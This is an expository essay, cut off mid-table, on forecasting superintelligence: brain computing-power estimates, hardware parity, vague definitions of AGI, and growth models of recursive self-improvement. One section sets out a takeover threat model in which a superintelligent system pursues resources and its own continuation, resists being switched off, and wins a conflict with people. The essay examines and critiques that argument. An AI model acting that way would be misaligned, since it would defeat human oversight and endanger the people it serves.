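# How soon AI could surpass human intelligence, and whether general intelligence is defined well enough to forecast it

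## The question, its terms and the two arguments

Superintelligence is the usual name for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. People have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1960s, and for about as long they have disagreed about whether it is possible, how quickly it would follow once machines matched people, and whether people could keep control of it. Two arguments shaped most of that debate. The first is that computers as powerful as the brain will soon lead to machines far smarter than people. The second is that a very capable machine pursuing almost any single goal without limit would be dangerous. Critics reply that "intelligence", as used in both arguments, is not defined clearly enough to support either conclusion or a predicted date.

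### What superintelligence means

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. These claims contain early versions of both later arguments. Vernor Vinge took them up in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that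 such a machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century.

The definition in the opening sentence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a machine that is superb at mathematics and poor at everything else does not qualify. A superintelligence could be a digital computer or a dish of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than a person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In *Superintelligence* (2009), he defined "intelligence" as the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and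 wisdom.

Both men define superintelligence by comparison with people. Neither gives a unit for measuring how much smarter one mind is than another, and readers must largely judge for themselves what "much" and "practically every" mean.

A machine could also pass the human mark in two quite different ways. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At a thousand times human speed it would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours, but it would reach nothing that a person could not have reached with enough time. A quality superintelligence is a better mind, able to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, explains quality by the gap between people and other animals: a chimpanzee's brain running a thousand times faster would presumably still not do algebra. (The book adds a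 third form, collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together. That is rather closer to the companies Bostrom had earlier excluded.)

Only speed has an obvious numerical measure. If the processor runs twice as fast, the same program thinks twice as fast, and Bostrom pointed out that a few such doublings would turn a human-level machine into a "weak superintelligence" without any new ideas. It is much less clear what doubling the quality of a mind would mean because, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, there are different ways to improve it. Showing that AI will think faster is therefore not enough to show that it will think better.

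### Computing power, models and tests

Operations per second are the number of elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, that a machine performs each second. By Bostrom's account, the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed about 1.5 trillion. Engineers often say "compute" instead, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this word can refer to the rate of calculation or to the chips that do it.

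Training compute is easy to confuse with running compute. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, while running compute is the number of operations per second the finished model needs in use. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and trains a model for ten million seconds, a little under four months, performs 10²² operations in total. Estimates of the brain's power are rates, so they bear directly on running compute, but they do not show how much training it would take to produce a program worth running.

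A large language model is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network of simple units, which improves the model's performance. Developers do not write the model's rules by hand.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings (for example, creating files or doing things on the web) with little or no human oversight. Bengio and colleagues define agents in roughly this way, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. But the field still has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

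A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is on real work. They note that having the test questions in the training data also inflates scores.

Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. A capabilities index avoids this problem by computing one score from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI uses results from models that took the same tests to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. A model gets a higher score by doing well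 on harder benchmarks.

Human-level AI means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work. It is more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several conflicting definitions.

### The hardware argument

Bostrom's 1998 paper gives the argument in full. It relies on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a fairly steady pace, which he took to be every twelve to eighteen months. The argument has five premises.

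1. The human brain performs a finite number of useful operations per second, and people can estimate that number.
2. Computers will soon perform as many (the point of hardware parity).
3. Researchers will find software that lets such a computer work as well as a brain, for instance by copying the principles on which brains learn.
4. A computer with matching hardware and matching software has human-level *intelligence*.
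5. Once machines have human-level *intelligence*, machines with far greater *intelligence* will follow soon.

If all five premises hold, superintelligence will arrive not long after the hardware does. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which implied that hardware would match it between 2004 and 2024. For the software, he made what he called "a wild guess" of fifteen years. He defended the last premise on the grounds that AI systems would help build better AI systems, processors would keep getting faster, investment would be heavy, and one machine could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. He also thought people would want superintelligence enough to build it, both for profit and for military advantage.

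He deliberately called this a "case for" superintelligence within the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that one could also make a case against it, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%.

The premises about the brain and the hardware concern quantities that people can at least debate with numbers, while the premise about software is a bet on research. The word "intelligence" first appears in the claim that a machine matching the brain is at human level, and the final step depends heavily on it. Critics object that the word changes its meaning between the two. "Human-level intelligence" refers to a list of abilities, the various things people can do. "Far greater intelligence" sounds like a single quantity, where a machine that has more of it is better able to increase it further. A list of abilities need not behave like that.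 A machine might keep improving at chip design without getting better at planning a year's work, and designing better AI may itself take a dozen skills that do not improve together.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, since a machine that improved several of the relevant skills at once would do just as well. That is possible, but it needs separate evidence, which the definition of superintelligence does not provide. Good's definition guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than people do, but it does not specify how much better each successor would be or how long each would take to build. The objection affects the speed part of the fifth premise least, because faster hardware speeds up every skill the machine already has.

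### The danger argument

The second argument needs no estimate of the brain and no date. It starts from a machine that already exists.

1. People build an AI system with much greater *intelligence* than their own.
2. Great *intelligence* can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so the system may have a goal that people would not have chosen.
3. Some means are useful for almost any goal, among them resources and continued existence, so the system will seek them (instrumental convergence).
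4. People need many of the same resources and may try to switch the system off, so its pursuit of those means brings it into conflict with them.
5. In such a conflict the side with much greater *intelligence* is likely to win.

A machine could harm people without hating them if it pursued a goal without limit and was very good at achieving it. A great deal therefore depends on the goals its builders give it. In 1998, Bostrom called it contentious whether programming could guarantee that a superintelligence would not harm people, though he expected that people would probably build one anyway. In 2009, he wrote that humanity's future might one day depend on whether people succeed in designing a system's goals to be "human-friendly", but he left open whether the outcome would be good or bad.

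Critics find a similar shift in the meaning of "intelligence" here. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is easiest to believe if intelligence means skill at finding means to an end. A chess program, for example, is good at winning but has no view on whether winning is worthwhile. To win a conflict with humanity, however, a machine would need a broader intelligence that includes science, strategy and an understanding of people. A mind that broad could presumably also reflect on its own aims, and critics think it unlikely that it would keep pursuing an absurd one. Defenders answer that many gifted and reflective people have held on to terrible aims. This seems a fair point against anyone who expects wisdom to come automatically with ability, but it doesn't show that the two can be separated at every level of ability. Defenders also still need to give one meaning of "intelligence"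 under which all five premises are plausible together.

### What a date is a date for

Anyone who forecasts superintelligence or AGI has to name an event as well as a year. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Good criteria specify what the machine must do, how well, by when, and who judges, in enough detail that two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether the conditions were met.

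Elon Musk's 2024 forecast had none of this. He guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human" probably around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, an open letter to Musk by Gary Marcus, disputed the prediction, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake on a bet against it to $10 million. The date has passed, but there is no way to say who was right because Musk named no task or test. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs up to December 2025, report that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which hardly any human can do, but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Each side can find support in that evidence. More testing would not settle the matter, because they disagree about what "smarter" means.

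Forecasters can also push back dates of this kind without admitting that they missed one. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), Musk answered "Next year" when asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI. By the end of 2025 he was saying that his company might reach AGI as soon as 2026.

A criterion for AGI helps only to the extent that its wording is precise. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a fairly concrete criterion to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. An AI system would qualify if it could launch and run a company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had been achieved. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he explained, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money*. On that reading, a company built on a short-lived craze would count. The same systems would have failed if Fridman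 had also required the company to keep its value for five years. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that this time he did not specify any definition or test.

Vague definitions did less harm when machines were far from human intelligence. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century had no resolution criteria, but in 2000 it was clear without them that no such machine existed. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, argued in 2026 that AGI was always a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and that today's best systems are now inside it because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Whether a forecast of AGI has come true then depends on the exact definition used. A forecaster can be exact by naming a benchmark, a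 score and a deadline, but the forecast is then about that score, and a machine may reach it without being what anybody meant by superintelligence.

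## Computing power equal to the human brain's

Hardware parity seems easier to date than AGI because, once someone has estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, anyone can look up when a computer first matched that estimate. Bostrom's 1998 dates were fairly accurate by this measure. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by far more than computers have improved since 1998, and no machine has reached human-level intelligence merely by exceeding one of those estimates.

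### Two ways to count the brain's operations

Bostrom's high estimate multiplies four numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and each has about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A synapse carries about 10² signals a second, and Bostrom put the information in each signal at 5 bits:

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The last factor is the oddest, because he counted each bit, a unit of information, as one operation without explaining why. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the brain's noise.

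The low estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

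Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer would have needed to run 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to match the chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that share of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody had measured the share Kasparov used.

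Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second is a thousand times Moravec's 10¹⁴ because Bostrom counted activity inside the brain, while Moravec estimated the computing power needed to reproduce its output. Bostrom's figure allows about a million operations per second for each neuron. Moravec's allows a thousand, which he agreed was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumes efficient programs that reproduce the joint output of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one, much as a program can give a pocket calculator's answers without simulating its transistors.

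Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, doubted that the retina was a good sample of the brain, because it is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network. Scaling by number of neurons instead of volume would also lower the estimate to 10¹² or 10¹³, since the brain has only about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg's own count of signals between groups of cortical neurons came to 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, but he accepted that using the retina might make the estimate too high or too low.

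Bostrom noticed that nobody can write an efficient substitute for a thousand neurons without knowing what those neurons do. If people could learn this only by first building a whole artificial brain, the reduction in computing power would come after human-level AI and could not help produce it. The low figure therefore assumes that researchers have already solved a good part of the software problem.

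### From operations to years

If computer speed doubles every d years, the fastest computer will match the brain in d × log₂(B/C) years, where C is the computer's current operations per second and B is the brain's. In December 1997, C was 1.5 × 10¹². Reaching 10¹⁴ takes about six doublings, or six years at 12 months each and nine years at 18 months each. Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008, although nine years from December 1997 ends at about the start of 2007. For the high figure of 10¹⁷, he gave 2015 to 2024. Those years fit the unrounded figure, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes a little over 17 doublings. Reaching 10¹⁷ takes 16 doublings, which would have given 2014 to 2022.

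The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, so even large errors in the estimate shift the date by only a few years. If the estimate is ten times too low, parity arrives three to five years later than forecast, and the two methods differ by only ten or fifteen years. A forecaster who knew very little about the brain could therefore still be fairly confident about the quarter-century in which parity would arrive, provided that computing power kept doubling. Bostrom, however, did not think Moore's law could support a prediction more than about fifteen years ahead.

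Computers reached the estimated speeds on time. Bostrom recorded in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. China's Sunway TaihuLight came close to the high figure in 2016, with 9.3 × 10¹⁶ according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), and the American machine Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Japan's Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020, exceeding even the unrounded estimate.

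Progress has slowed slightly since. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers, put China's LineShine first in June 2026, with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The top speed doubled about every 13 months between 1997 and Blue Gene/L, and about every 19 months from then until LineShine. Part of the growth came from bigger budgets. The US government paid $94 million for a machine it had on order in 1997, with a speed of 3 × 10¹² operations per second, whereas Fugaku and its development cost about $1 billion. Bostrom had decided by 2000 that computing power per dollar was the measure to watch, and between those two machines it doubled only about every 20 months (ignoring inflation).

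In his 2005 postscript about Blue Gene/L, Bostrom also noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. When he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50% in 2008, supercomputers had exceeded the low estimate of the brain's computing power for more than two years.

### Later estimates of the brain

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a copy of it as software. The computing power needed depends on how much of the biology the copy has to include. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) lists Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. A network of neurons that exchange spikes (brief electrical pulses used as signals) needs 10¹⁸ operations per second.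 Adding the electrical behaviour inside each cell raises this to 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵.

These figures are so much higher than Moravec's because the builders of an emulation copy every detail of the brain that might matter, rather than relying on an understanding of what each group of neurons does. They also have to scan a brain, and a fast enough computer doesn't help with that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes, and that slicing, staining and imaging the tissue would limit the pace even with unlimited automation.

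The most thorough later estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method, which is a more careful version of Bostrom's, asks how many operations it takes to model neurons and synapses well enough to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.
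- The functional method is Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain that programs can already imitate and scales up. Carlsmith gave this less weight because it isn't clear what the visual cortex is doing, or how far the retina resembles the rest of the brain.
- The limit method sets a ceiling. Physics fixes a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and the brain has a known energy budget.
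- The communication method works from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. None of these figures is a minimum, because it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that less would not be.

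Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, acknowledged that the evidence was weak. The experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates. Some assumed that simple models of neurons were enough unless shown otherwise, while others wanted proof before leaving out any biological detail. Experiments could not settle the disagreement, because neuroscientists did not know what most brain circuits were doing. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasts, found published estimates as high as 10²⁸, though it thought some of the estimates it listed were not credible.

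### The estimates against today's machines

Carlsmith compared his figures with the V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The H100, released two generations later in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ by Nvidia's specification, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. Newer chips exist, but analysts still measure data centres in "H100-equivalents". ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that, by Epoch AI's count for November 2026, the two largest AI data centres together had the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. The largest known sites had the computing power of 15.8 million H100s in total.

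| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Hardware that performs as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L in 2005; one V100 chip by 2020 |
| Carlsmith | Mainly models of neurons and synapses | 10¹⁵ | One H100 chip |
| Bostrom, high figure | Every signal at every synapse | 10¹⁷ | Summit in 2018; about 100 H100s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | Five supercomputers in 2026 |
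| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation with electrical detail | 10²² | The largest AI data centres, all added together |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation with cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | None |

By most of these estimates, computers already have as much computing power as the brain, and by Carlsmith's best guess a single chip is enough. But the comparison is less solid than the table suggests, because a computer's speed depends on what it is computing. LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁸ is its score on a benchmark of high-precision arithmetic, which suits supercomputers well. With less precise numbers it runs 3.6 times faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). On a benchmark that depends much more on moving data in and out of memory, it scores 2.2 × 10¹⁶, a hundredth as much, which was still the best result in the world in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).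 No computer has yet reached Bostrom's 10¹⁷ on that benchmark.

Memory is another difficulty. Bostrom and Moravec both observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and Bostrom concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. AI chips have much less memory relative to their speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, or about one byte for every 12,000 operations per second. Moravec put the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, and matching that would take more than a thousand H100s, even if a single one were fast enough. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication were adequate, and he warned readers not to conclude from his figures that any particular computer could match a brain.

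Moravec was also wrong about who would buy the computing power. He thought nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available at low cost, so he based his forecast on when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. Companies have instead spent so much on AI that it has crowded out scientific supercomputers. The November 2026 list of supercomputers had only 27 new entries, the fewest since the list began in 1993, according to Tom's Hardware.

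### The price of a brain's worth of computing

For an employer, whether the computing costs less than a worker matters more than the speed of the world's fastest machine. Grace calculated the hourly cost of running such computers for AI Impacts in 2015. At that year's prices, a computer matching Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour, a brain emulation with spiking neurons about $100,000, and one with full cell chemistry about $1 trillion.

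The $3 figure counts heavily against a simple version of the hardware argument. If Moravec's estimate was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, machines should already have been replacing people who earned $100 an hour. They were not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Grace could not tell which, and neither can anyone else while estimates of the brain's computing power span so many orders of magnitude. Each time a machine passes one estimate without thinking like a person, someone who believes hardware matters most can switch to a higher one.

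AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used the same comparison to estimate the probability of reaching human-level hardware by different dates. It defined this as hardware that does as many computations as a brain at a similar cost, and valued a person's time at $100 an hour. Over three years, the usual life of a computer, that comes to about $2.6 million. AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, based on how fast it passes messages around. Matching the brain at that price would therefore take between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per second for each dollar of hardware. Cheap hardware in 2017 offered between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁰, and performance per dollar was improving by between 16% and 78% a year. Combining the extremes of these ranges gave dates from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that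 human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

In 2015, Grace assumed that the price of computing power fell tenfold every four years. Two years later, AI Impacts reported that the recent pace was closer to tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

### Bostrom's route to the software

According to Bostrom, programmers would need a set of learning rules, a starting structure and a rich supply of experience to copy how the brain learns. Cameras and microphones could provide the experience. The starting structure worried him more, because if evolution had built a separate intricate circuit for every human ability, programmers would have to reproduce them all.

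Bostrom's evidence that they would not came mostly from the cortex. When experimenters replaced the normal input to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains with signals from the eyes, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use the visual cortex to read Braille. When a young cortex is damaged, other areas often take over. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. Bostrom added that human intelligence evolved too quickly for evolution to have built much specific knowledge into it. He inferred that a very few learning rules, perhaps two or three, produce most of what the adult cortex can do, and guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about them by about 2012.

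Bostrom admitted some exceptions. If people lose the hippocampus, no other region takes over its role, and they cannot learn new facts. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no abstract language, so a big, flexible cortex is evidently not enough to produce it. He suggested that some fairly simple difference might explain this, which is possible, but he could not say what it was.

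Neuroscience had not explained how the brain processes information by 2012, and by Carlsmith's account it still had not by 2020. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but they still could not build a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also describes a test in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processed information.

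AI researchers instead got their learning rule from engineering, using backpropagation, which Bostrom had considered and doubted. It works out how much each connection in an artificial network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Bostrom wrote that it worked for up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. He also could not see where the correct answers would come from outside specialised tasks. In 2012, the year he had picked for neuroscience, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used backpropagation to train a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons on two graphics chips, and won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Language models address his other doubt by predicting the next word, so any text supplies the correct answers.

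So Bostrom was right that a general learning method with enough experience could replace hand-written knowledge, but wrong about where the method would come from. That mistake also weakens his hardware estimate. The brain's operations per second are a sensible guide to the computing power needed by a program that works like a brain, but a much weaker guide for one that works differently, which might need far more or far less.

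### Whether parity is necessary or sufficient

Matching the brain's computing power is not enough to match human intelligence. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018, but nobody had a program that could use that power to do what a person does in either year.

Matching the brain's computing power probably isn't necessary either. At tasks like chess and arithmetic, a program can do far better than people with much less computing power than the brain has. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a thirtieth of the power that Moravec attributed to a brain, and Moravec rated people at less than one instruction per second at arithmetic because they do it so inefficiently. Carlsmith makes the general point that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. AI Impacts adds that good software can make up for weak hardware, and vice versa, so human-level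 AI might arrive before hardware matches the brain or long after.

Grace nevertheless argued that human-level AI was disproportionately likely to arrive around the time computers matched the brain's computing power. If the brain's methods are simple, somebody will find them soon after the hardware allows it. This is a reasonable bet, somewhat supported by how much more capable AI became during the decade Moravec had named. But much of the computing behind that progress went into training, which neither Moravec's estimate nor Bostrom's covers.

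Running a model takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. If a brain-sized program ran at 10¹⁵ operations per second and needed as much experience as a thirty-year-old, or about a billion seconds, training it would take 10²⁴ operations. One H100 would need thirty years to do this, while the two largest data centres of 2026 could in principle do it in about eight minutes. Nobody knows, though, whether a program could learn from so little experience. Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith, used his estimates to forecast when such training would become affordable.

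Even the 10²⁴ figure covers only the computation needed to train a program once its designers know how to build it, not the designs that fail along the way. Moravec tried to put a limit on that search by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments". He argued that if blind trial and error could do it, engineers could too. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a forecast would also need to include the resources each trial would take and how the number of trials depends on researchers and machines. Nobody had those figures, and they can't be worked out from the hourly price of running a brain.

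### Too little hardware as the reason for AI's early failures

Moravec expected AI to succeed soon despite decades of disappointment, because he thought the field had lacked computing power. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, which he compared to an insect's brain, because funding had shrunk as fast as computers improved. Laboratories that had used machines costing millions of dollars in the 1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the mid-1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. Computer companies had kept providing their best machines for chess programs, which improved throughout.

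Bostrom adopted this explanation and concluded that the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s was no evidence against AI later on.

Hanson objected that the fields where progress had followed computing power, such as chess and vision, were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the main obstacle there. In their own fields they thought the obstacle was knowledge, and Moravec had not shown that they were wrong. Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the best one. If it depended on the typical one, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving their budgets to the rest. On Moravec's assumptions, 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could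 make all the necessary discoveries, because much of research is luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a significant concession, since it makes the number of people trying things a second limit alongside hardware.

Włodzisław Duch, another commentator on the paper, gave Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s as a counterexample. The project set out to build machines that performed huge numbers of logical inferences per second, but little came of it.

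The later history of AI is better evidence for Moravec than anything he had in 1998. At a million operations per second, training the image-recognition network in Carlsmith's example would have taken about 300,000 years, so no researcher in 1975 could have discovered by experiment that large trained networks work. Duch's example remains a problem for Moravec, because many AI programs of the time relied on hand-written rules, and there is little reason to think faster machines would have made them succeed. The early researchers had the wrong methods, but they also lacked the hardware to find better ones.

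This explanation can also account for failure on machines with a hundred-millionth of the brain's estimated power more easily than for the absence of general AI after 2005, when the fastest computers had passed Moravec's figure. His defenders can reply that AI researchers did not have access to those computers, a delay for which Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years, or that matching the brain takes more than 10¹⁴ operations per second after all. Either may be true, but both replies postpone the forecast date after the fact.

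## The step from human-level AI to superintelligence

Even if the hardware and software exist for a machine to do whatever a person can do, the hardware argument still needs the premise that machines far more capable than people will soon follow. Bostrom defended this premise in a few paragraphs in 1998, and economists have since turned his main reason into a growth model with a clear threshold. AI progress would keep speeding up above the threshold and slow down below it. Published estimates fall on both sides, and some of the dispute is about what the model leaves out.

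### Bostrom's four reasons

Bostrom's most dependable reason is that chips keep getting faster. If their speed doubles every 18 months, a human-level machine will think eight times as fast after four and a half years. But this speedup produces only weak superintelligence, and it depends on chips continuing to improve.

AI systems can also copy skills from one another, which spreads the best existing ability without raising it. Bostrom thought it might be possible to combine the best parts of several AIs into one, but only if their designers had built them from standard modules.

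Bostrom's third reason was that he expected improvements in AI to become far more valuable around human level, which would attract more funding. Bigger budgets speed up research, but they can't keep multiplying. He himself wrote that funding for chip research would level off sooner or later.

The remaining reason is that AIs would help to build better AIs, which would in turn help to build even better ones. Only this feedback could keep progress accelerating with no further help from people or chip factories. Bostrom did not estimate how strong the feedback would be, and he concluded only that superintelligence would be technologically feasible "not long" after human-level AI.

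### Good's argument and what it assumes

Good made the feedback argument in 1965, and thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that the explosion may not follow, because each machine may design a better successor while the improvements shrink. If the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale, and each later improvement is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

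The philosopher David Chalmers brought the missing assumption into the open in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as a human.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
3. If that exists, there will later be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, for example by adding computing power or improving a learning algorithm. For the third, he needed what he called a proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds, a machine 10% better than its designer can design one 10% better than itself, and the gains compound. Chalmers recognised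 that diminishing returns could make the thesis false.

Bostrom wrote the same idea as a rate in his 2014 book:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the well-directed effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. At first people supply the effort. Once the system does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, the doublings get closer together, and if it rises faster than the effort does, they get further apart. The conclusion therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, which the formula does not specify.

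It also treats intelligence as a single quantity with a rate of change, which is open to the objection that human-level intelligence is a list of abilities. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that even if intelligence is a single quantity, it might be something like an IQ score, and a machine could score very highly and still be useless at building AI.

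### A growth model with a threshold

Modern versions of the argument avoid part of this problem by tracking software instead of intelligence. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the software level A can stand for the number of hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computation produces. If A doubles, the same computers do twice as much research. The model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it is:

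growth rate of A = A⁻ᵇ × Rᵏ

R is research effort. The exponent k is the return to effort, so if k is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually expect k to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling the software level halves the pace of progress for the same effort.

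While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers. If AI does all the research on a constant stock of computers, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to Aᵏ⁻ᵇ. Each software improvement makes the AI researchers more productive but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If k is larger than b, the gain in productivity outweighs the extra difficulty and progress accelerates. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = k/b.

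A small difference can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that b is 1 and the first doubling of the software takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before.

| k | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
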